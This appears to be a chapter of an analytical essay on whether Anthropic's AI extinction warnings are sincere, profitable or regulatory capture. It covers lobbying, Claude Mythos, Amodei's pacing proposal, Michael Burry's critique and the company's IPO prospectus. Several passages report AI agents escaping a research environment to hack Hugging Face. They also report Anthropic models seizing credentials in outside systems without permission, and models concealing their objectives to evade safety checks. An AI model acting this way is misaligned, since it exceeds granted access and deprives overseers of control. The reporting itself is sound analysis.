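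Sacks has a better case against Anthropic's later proposals. In June 2026 the company suggested federal rules for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. In October it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Sacks warned that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He also conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

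The computing threshold alone would cover companies far smaller than the biggest labs. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, paired 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a training cost of $100 million, so a tenth as much computing might cost around $10 million, which many startups can raise. However, Anthropic's June proposal covered only companies that also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research and development, according to *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026). A startup would therefore have to become very large before the rules applied to it. The spending condition could cover a lab with no revenue, such as SSI, if it spent Nvidia's money quickly, but such labs are closer to being Anthropic's competitors than most startups are.

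### Who would lose from what Anthropic wants

Anthropic evidently knows that rules can hurt small companies, because it says so when it defends exempting them. It is hard to believe that Anthropic supported SB 53 in order to hurt small companies when it helped exempt them from the bill's main requirements. In Massachusetts, it supported a bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

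Anthropic loses little from an exemption for startups, though, because few startups compete with it. A critic would do better to ask how the rules would affect its serious rivals, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were warning policymakers about the most powerful of these. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that labs with closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones.

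Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw an open model or repair its safeguards once people have copied it. He is right, though a rule based on this would also help Anthropic sell its closed models. Amodei has said he wants rules that address the particular risks of open-weight models while leaving room for them. Sacks thinks advanced AI is too powerful to leave to a few companies, and says Amodei thinks it is too powerful to hand out. They disagree about whether misuse by many people is worse than control by a few, and their financial interests don't show which of them is right.

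The October draft prompted the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wanted rules that were too weak. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the labs, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

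Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft AI bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim thinks the company's business interests won out over its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

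Sacks and Hashim could both be right. A bill that placed few requirements on Anthropic and many on smaller companies would be a clear case of regulatory capture. But the terms Hashim dislikes would protect every developer, including Anthropic's competitors, from government intervention, so they look more like ordinary lobbying for lighter rules than a plan to shut out rivals.

Research on industry influence also gives more support to the worry about weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are opinions from a small group, and they don't measure how often capture happens.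 Still, "agenda-setting" could describe a lab that persuades lawmakers to think about extinction before jobs or privacy, which it could do without lying or asking for any rule against startups.

### What the warnings have cost Anthropic

The claim that Anthropic exaggerates on purpose has the least evidence. Nobody has published a memo or recording in which its leaders privately dismiss the risks they describe in public. Newcomer and Dotan argue that the company's long record points to sincerity, since its founders were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. They also mention that the founders may have been overcautious and a little too fond of science fiction, though neither would mean they were lying.

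Supporting regulation has also brought Anthropic political trouble. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back California's SB 53, and David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, attacked the company about a month later. A company that cared only about favourable federal rules would have had good reason to stay friendly with the people likely to write them. Amodei tried to limit the damage with a reply to Sacks that praised Trump's AI plan and quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly, but he did not withdraw his support for the law.

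In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even some opponents of the company's policies objected. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which both favour light regulation, called the intervention "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. Officials may have been punishing Anthropic for its politics, but this is conjecture. In 2025 Sacks had denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. A reasonable conjecture is that the episode explains why Anthropic's draft bill sets such strict conditions for blocking a model.

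These costs are evidence against a calculated strategy, but they don't rule one out. Anthropic may have misjudged how the administration would react, or decided that friendlier state governments and a later president were worth the trouble. The warnings have advantages too. Newcomer and Dotan say that Anthropic's stance helps it recruit and keep the best researchers, and critics call the warnings the best possible marketing. The company's annualised revenue rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion in the ten months after Sacks's post, so the political fight hasn't stopped customers from buying.

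### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

If all the claims about Anthropic's motives were true, people should give its warnings less weight, but they would still have to decide how likely the dangers it warns about are.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that an honest lab would issue warnings for 80 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, for 20 percent of safe ones. After a warning from that lab, the person should raise the estimate to about 31 percent (0.08 ÷ 0.26). If a lab wanted regulation and issued warnings for every model, its warnings would provide no information. The estimate should then stay at 10 percent rather than fall to zero, because the lab's motive is a reason to discount its warning but not any other evidence of danger.

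Some of the other reasons to worry about AI come from people who gain nothing when Anthropic gets what it wants. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident embarrassed OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. One break-in doesn't show that AI could wipe out humanity, but people can learn from it without trusting Amodei.

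Reassurances about AI call for the same skepticism as warnings. Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", but there is fair reason not to take his word for it. He made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* suggests he worries about regulatory capture by everyone but himself.

### Podcasts, portfolios and parties

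In June 2026 Sacks wrote that his accusation had been controversial when he made it, and pointed out how many people were now repeating it. Some of that agreement was not independent. Gurley and Baker made their remarks on *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts with Jason Calacanis, who told Gurley that Anthropic's leaders had delusions of grandeur. But the argument had already appeared outside the podcast in 2025, when the libertarian magazine Reason published *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*.

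Financial interests line up with opinions in several cases, though not in all of them.

| Investor | Interest | View of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | His firm owns shares in Anthropic | A responsible lab |
| Elon Musk | Runs a competing lab | Sided with Sacks in October 2025 |
| Gavin Baker | His fund owns shares in SSI | Its leader makes the public fear AI |
| Joe Lonsdale | Owns a small stake in Anthropic and runs a firm that backs other startups | A superb company with dangerous policies |

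Four people are too few to show that money causes opinions, and their beliefs may have guided their investments, as Andreessen's may have. Past working relationships explain even less, since Sacks, Musk and Hoffman all worked at PayPal in its early years and ended up on different sides.

There is clearer evidence that party politics plays a part, because the people involved brought it up themselves. When Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks attacked Hoffman's political donations. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser and formerly a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that effective altruists and the "AI safety industrial complex" had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence. Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". But the Senate's nearly unanimous vote against a ban on state AI laws, and a House safety bill with sponsors from both parties, are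 hard to explain if the dispute is simply between Republicans and Democrats.

Khosla called effective altruism a religion, Andreessen called concern about AI risk a cult, and Gurley talked about a deity. This religious language shifts the disagreement from evidence to what sort of people the other side are, and Clark's talk of creatures in the dark made that shift easier. Amodei does a milder version of this when he contrasts Silicon Valley libertarians with everyone "outside of this bubble".

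Investors may repeat these descriptions partly to show which group they belong to, and an investor surrounded by sceptics may find it awkward to take the warnings seriously. This is conjecture, since no study has measured it. A researcher could compare what the same investors said about AI risk before and after they bought shares in Anthropic, changed firms or joined the government. If their views changed with their colleagues but not with their shareholdings, group identity would be the better explanation.

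## Claude Mythos and the calls to slow down: are warnings a sales pitch?

Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture think it warns about AI to get rules that hold back its rivals. A simpler charge is that the warnings help sell its models and shares. Two episodes in 2026 gave investors reason to discuss this charge. In April, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, and restricted access to it because it was so good at hacking. In September, people at the company warned of human extinction, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, weeks before Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares.

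### A model "too good at hacking"

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised participants up to $100 million of free use.

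Venture investors were discussing Amodei's motives within days. The agenda for that week's episode of 20VC included a segment on why Mythos was a "quantum leap in cyber risk". The next segment, "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", covered criticism of Amodei by Jason Lemkin, a software startup investor, and a third was about whether founders were using doom as a marketing tool.

Accusing a company of crying wolf is different from accusing it of using doom as a marketing tool. The boy in the fable raises false alarms, but he isn't selling anything, and a wolf does eventually come. A company could use doom to market itself even if all its warnings were true.

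### September's warnings and the plan to slow down

The September episode began when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, quotes him as saying that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years.

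On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it could increasingly help build its own successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents, according to the independent evaluator METR. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

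The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

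Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones might go wrong. But he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

According to Eastmoney's *AI巨头呼吁慢节奏* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed a deliberate pace. Anthropic had already made a similar proposal in June, suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it. It published that post days after filing confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*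 (Stan, 2026) adds that both labs called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for public offerings within the same fortnight.

### Michael Burry's four reasons

The best-known attack on the September proposal came from Michael Burry, a hedge fund investor who made a fortune by betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In a post on X the day after Amodei's essay, he called it "self-serving" for AI executives to talk of slowing down. Griffing (2026), in *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*, notes that President Trump called the panic a hoax the same week. Mark (2026), in *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger*, reproduces Burry's four reasons, which were roughly these:

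1. Large language models are not AI and will not become artificial general intelligence, so there is nothing to slow down.
2. Competitors are catching up fast, and slowing down helps the companies in front.
3. Public offerings need hype, and "we are so awesome it could become dangerous" is hype.
4. The proposal provides cover for growth that is slowing anyway, as the offerings look likely to be postponed.

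The first reason is the weakest. Burry had argued in July that the industry made a "bad start" by building AI around language, according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has AI valuation concerns*. Even if he is right, a program doesn't need general intelligence to break into a computer, and OpenAI's agents had just done so. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the coding at the big AI companies. A company could develop these abilities faster or slower, whatever Burry calls them.

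The second reason depends on who slows down. Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead of a rival. If both work at half speed, the rival will need a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current position. If only the leader works at half speed, the rival will catch up within a year. Amodei's second step would bind labs in democratic countries, but Chinese developers could carry on unless the third step also worked. Burry expects cheap open models to challenge the expensive ones, and Amodei's plan would help Anthropic against those models only if their developers had to slow down too. Still, Amodei admits the commercial attraction when he writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

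Burry's fourth reason fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Altman had already said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Sina's *《大空头》原型Burry：“我们AI强大到危险”是炒作* (2026) says a delay would suit a company that had reportedly lost tens of billions of dollars in 2025 and whose revenue might be slowing. But Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, and it went ahead with its offering. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company would make an adjusted operating profit for the second quarter in a row.

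Burry also had money at stake. He had sold short Nvidia and other AI stocks, so he would profit if their prices fell, and on 1 July he bet against the memory chip maker Micron at $1,051.87 a share. By the start of October he was hoping for a market crash to stop both labs from going public, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash*. But his incentives were mixed. Persuading investors that AI companies' growth was slowing would help his bets, but persuading them that nobody would really slow down might hurt them, because a real slowdown would probably reduce demand for chips.

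Anthropic does not appear to have answered Burry directly. In his essay, published a day earlier, Amodei mentions that people accuse the company of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture when it publicises risks or asks for regulation. He replies that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", and cites the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the danger is real. Readers can check the attack without trusting Anthropic, since it happened at a competitor.

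Sina raises an objection that is harder to answer. If Amodei truly feared extinction, would he hurry towards an offering that might raise $100 billion to develop more models? The essay's reply is that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian governments will have it to themselves. Someone who believed that could sincerely raise the money, but someone who only wanted to be rich could make the same argument. Anthropic's case is also weaker because the one step it took alone, letting in outside evaluators, doesn't slow anything down by itself.

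### How danger can raise demand

In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked several analysts and investors about the extinction warnings two days before Amodei's essay. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the danger might help the companies. He reasoned that if AI is such a serious threat, governments and businesses will have to spend money on AI to defend themselves, which makes it a necessity rather than an optional purchase. Singh said attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the meetings at which a company presents itself to possible buyers of its shares.

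Suppose a bank thinks it has a 2 percent chance each year of suffering an AI-assisted attack that would cost it $500 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so a model that would halve the risk is worth $5 million a year to the bank. If a warning from Anthropic convinces the bank that the chance is really 10 percent, the same model is worth $25 million a year. Even an accurate warning can therefore raise the model's value to the bank without any improvement in the model.

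Singh's argument works well for hacking, because a model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a company that wants to repair them. It works much less well for extinction, because a bank that buys Claude to search its own software gets no protection against a model that escapes its developer and kills everyone, and buying more AI might make that slightly more likely. The argument therefore better explains why Anthropic might gain from talking about Mythos than why an Anthropic researcher would put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent.

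The company that gives the warning also doesn't get all of the gain. A frightened bank could buy from OpenAI or Google instead. Anthropic would benefit most when customers believed that only it had a capable enough model, as many did in April.

Other people in finance ignored the extinction warnings. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said that whether a company might end civilisation didn't come up in meetings. Peck points out that investors can't do much to hedge against that risk. Mark Malek, the investment chief at the brokerage Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure with financial consequences, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

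The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, however, warned of "Terminator risk" after the Hugging Face attack, citing the agents' deception and self-sacrifice, according to Webull.

### What the warnings could cost

The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that investors were "all over the map". Some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute everyone else's. The fear had some basis, because the government had already intervened in June, when it made Anthropic suspend models including Mythos 5, a successor to the one announced in April.

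A small chance of government intervention can cancel a substantial gain in sales. If warnings raise the company's value by 5 percent but also create a 10 percent chance that the government will intervene in a way that halves it, shareholders end up slightly worse off on average (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975). Nobody knows the true figures, so an investor could reasonably think the warnings were good or bad for the share price.

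Customers also had reason to worry. A startup that builds its product on Claude relies on the next model being better, and may have promised its own investors that it will be. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the labs' pledges unsettled some of these companies, though it was unclear how the pledges would affect the public offerings.

AI-linked shares fell on 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay. Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry Is Pushing Back on AI-Slowdown Calls* treats CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing power to AI developers, as the most direct tests because they depend on growing demand from the labs. The fall is evidence against the idea that investors saw the essay as an advertisement for the industry, but it is weak evidence, since it covers only one day's prices and CoreWeave and Nebius are suppliers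 rather than labs.

Both sides tend to miss the distinction between warning that AI is dangerous, which may increase demand for it, and promising to develop it more slowly, which gives customers less to buy. Mythos fits Singh's argument because Anthropic described a threat and offered selected customers a defence. The September essay also described a threat, but it offered to delay development.

### Is the warning false, insincere or profitable?

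Calling a warning a sales pitch can mean that it is false, that the person giving it doesn't believe it, or that it makes that person money. These claims are separate. For example, a locksmith who warns neighbors about burglars will sell more locks even if the warning is true and sincere.

Critics of the labs make different claims. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thinks AI leaders are zealots who project their anxiety onto everyone else. Sharp mentions their financial incentives but allows that they may be sincere. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Saanya Ojha defends Amodei in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, which discusses an essay he published in January. Ojha rejects the idea that he stokes fear to protect his market position and sees "genuine obligation" instead.

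| | Is the warning false? | Is it insincere? | Is it profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burry | Yes | Strongly implied | Yes |
| Sharp | Mostly | Probably not | Possibly |
| Trent | Not the main complaint | Implied | Yes |
| Singh | No view given | No view given | Yes |
| Ojha | Takes it seriously | No | Not the motive |

Sharp has the most to say about whether the warnings are false. He argues that building a biological weapon is difficult, that launching nuclear missiles takes several people, and that banks keep offline backups. These are good reasons to doubt that a rogue AI could easily kill billions of people. They apply less to the botnet Amodei describes, which would need only many badly protected computers.

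Sharp also calls the fears unfalsifiable. That is fair for a 10 percent chance of extinction, which no single outcome could refute. The botnet warning is more specific, because Amodei said such a swarm might exist between March and September 2027. If nobody has taken over the internet by then, Amodei could still say that a swarm would have been capable of it, but evaluators could test that claim on simulated networks.

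### What the marketing claim predicts

If the warnings are mainly marketing, they should appear when Anthropic needs money. At first sight they do.

| Warning | Nearby fundraising |
|---|---|
| January 2026: Amodei's essay on "civilization-level damage" | $30 billion round in February |
| April 2026: Mythos | $65 billion round in May |
| June 2026: a slowdown might benefit the world | Confidential filing days earlier |
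| September 2026: the extinction warnings and pacing essay | Public filing in October |

The description of the January essay comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The pattern is weak evidence that the warnings were a sales pitch, because Anthropic was raising money so often. If a warning is suspicious whenever it comes in the same month as one of these four events or in the two months before it, nine of the first ten months of 2026 qualify, all but July. Warnings issued on random dates would usually have looked suspicious too.

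The overlap dates back to at least early 2025. A profile reposted on Readwise describes Anthropic's staff testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet for dangerous abilities days before its release, while Amodei was closing a round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Such timing would be good evidence that the warnings are a sales pitch only if they became rarer or milder when Anthropic had no shares to sell, and it has had few such periods.

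Altman and Amodei also wrote about AI's dangers before they had anything to sell, which is not what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, while working at Google, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how AI systems might cause accidents. The paper is technical and doesn't predict extinction, but it shows that Amodei was interested in the subject five years before Anthropic's first funding round.

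A less clear-cut example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in February 2019 because people might misuse it. Sharp notes that Amodei, then at OpenAI, was among those who thought it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, so this looks like a false alarm. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit when it gave the warning, but it set up its capped-profit company a month later. Early warnings show that the worry came before the business, but business considerations may still have affected how often or how forcefully the labs have repeated it since.

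Sincere people should also be willing to lose money by being cautious, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos. It hasn't said how much. If its annualised revenue was $30 billion at the time and a full release would have added 10 percent for two months, the restriction would have cost about $500 million, plus the cost of the free credits.

That is a lot of money, but a slightly higher share price could have made up for it. In May Anthropic sold about 6.7 percent of itself for $65 billion. If investors had valued the company 1 percent lower before putting in their money, it would have had to give up another 0.06 percent of itself, worth about $600 million. So if excitement about Mythos raised the valuation by 1 percent, that would have covered the lost revenue. Anthropic also planned to charge participants five times the price of its best public model once their credits ran out,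 and it may not have had enough computing power to offer such a large model to everyone. The lost revenue is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, although a company that cared only about revenue might not have risked losing it.

The strongest evidence is about whether the hacking claims were true, and it shows that Anthropic did not make up Mythos's hacking ability to impress people. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos in April and found that it succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop it, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

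Three months later OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. The models were not Anthropic's, but the attack supports Anthropic's broader claim that AI systems of this generation can do serious hacking, even when nobody asks them to. Sharp replies that the behaviour was not emergent, that safety organisations described it too dramatically and that it did very little damage. Amodei agrees about the damage, but he and Sharp disagree about what the next swarm could do. The test results are better evidence on that question than either man's motives.

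An advertiser would also choose dangers that make the product look good. Claiming that a model is so good at hacking that it must be kept from criminals is excellent advertising, because it suggests both power and control. A warning that the company may lose control of its model is a poor way to sell it, particularly to a bank that wants to connect it to customers' accounts. Amodei's essay discloses that similar, though less severe, incidents had happened at Anthropic, which gives a cautious buyer a reason to hesitate. The marketing explanation is much more convincing for Mythos than for the September warnings, and least convincing for Coxon, who gave up a job to issue one.

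Finally, if Amodei had been warning people only to sell the offering, he should have grown quieter once it was well under way. By 1 December Anthropic had a Nasdaq ticker, and Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*, reported that Amodei had published another essay, in which he called the present the most treacherous stretch of AI's development and asked for state and federal speed limits on the most advanced models. Burry could say the pitch had continued, since a listed company still benefits from attention. But Anthropic's new shareholders would now bear part of the cost if a government took the advice.

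## Anthropic's public offering: buying shares in a company that warns of extinction

Anthropic published the prospectus for its public offering on 26 October 2026, six weeks after Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main dangers to its business, known as risk factors, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic therefore had to include warnings that Michael Burry had dismissed as hype. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a parody published in September, called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor".

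### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that some of its own people share this concern. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risk factors fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

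Some of the risk factors describe events that have already happened. Four Anthropic models got into other organisations' real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

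Anthropic also warns that it may become less able to notice such problems. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

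In the filing's passage on insurance, Anthropic says that a catastrophic accident could be too large for any one insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has promised to cover some losses without limit, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic would therefore probably have to pay for a much larger disaster mostly with its own money.

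### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who takes the possibility of extinction very seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

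Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Mills compares the prospectus with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people believe. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. A reader who sees only that AI "could" pose an existential risk might guess that the chance is one in a thousand. Anthropic's lawyers could fairly reply that nobody can substantiate a figure. But Mowshowitz has the better case on the narrower question of whether the prospectus's wording is milder than those beliefs.

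The length of the warnings is poor evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere, because shareholders may sue a company for leaving out a danger but seldom sue one for listing too many.

Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understates how much it would give up for safety, which matters more to shareholders than the wording about extinction. Shareholders would lose money if the company held back its best model for six months, so they would want to know beforehand if it was willing to do that. He thinks Anthropic won't slow down alone. Its main business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

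In September, Amodei had cited AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. A week after publishing the prospectus, Anthropic amended it to say that the company might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress because of AI. Reaching that threshold would trigger extra safety rules, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic is warning the public about the same development that it presents to investors as its path to success. The two positions are consistent only if one accepts Anthropic's usual argument that careful companies should get there first.

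The amendment also shows why slowing down would be expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Mills notes that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, so if Anthropic held back a model, it would still have to pay for many of the computers meant to run it.

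### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's operating business. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors only have to weigh its mission, whereas OpenAI's early investors signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission first even if they lost everything.

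The duty is also hard to enforce. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over it only if together they own enough stock. For a listed company, the required holding is at most $2 million worth. People who own no shares can't sue over the duty, even if the company has harmed them.

The composition of the board may therefore matter more than the legal duty. Anthropic has divided its stock into five classes:

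| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, with rare exceptions | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| E | Other employees | A few limited matters | No |

The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Public shareholders have almost no power. If every one of them voted against the founders on a general matter, they would lose 50.1 percent to 49.9 percent.

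The trust has the right to choose most of the board, but it has less power than this suggests. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, and it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks its members look better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff threatened to leave and forced them to take him back. Anthropic's rules give employees a formal role in such a conflict. This makes a sudden crisis less likely, which investors should like. It also makes the trust less useful when a popular chief executive and well-paid employees want to take a risk that outsiders think they shouldn't, which is the case that most worries safety advocates.

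Investors had expected the structure to affect the price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public benefit status could lead some of them to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026) scored this part of Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, which left much more room for a fall than a rise.

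One cost of Anthropic's unusual priorities already appears in its accounts. Rijo reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, which includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The larger cause of the loss was $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, so generosity was not the main expense. (Anthropic's adjusted figures, which leave out some costs, showed a profit.)

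### The price of refusing the Pentagon

The prospectus also covers Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Congress created such designations mainly to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying on government systems through suppliers.

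Anthropic sued, and Nolan reports that a federal district court largely agreed with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Investors who bought shares in November therefore did not know how the dispute would end.

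Anthropic's 2025 contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, about 1.2 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The dispute could cost Anthropic much more if it affects business with other customers. The company warns that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. If the dispute drove away 2 percent of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $340 million every quarter.

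Investors evidently thought the company could bear this. In May, about three months after Trump's order, they put $65 billion into Anthropic at two and a half times its February valuation. Any advice they gave Amodei in private is less well documented. They may have wanted him to compromise and still invested, because revenue was growing fast enough to make the shares attractive despite the fight.

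The refusal is better evidence of sincerity than a risk factor in a prospectus, because Anthropic opposed a powerful customer and held its position when the government retaliated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company generally with bold stands but considers its safety culture inadequate. The dispute also concerned how people should use AI rather than whether they can keep control of it, so a company could refuse to help with surveillance and still take too many risks in the race to build a self-improving system.

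### The sale and the first weeks of trading

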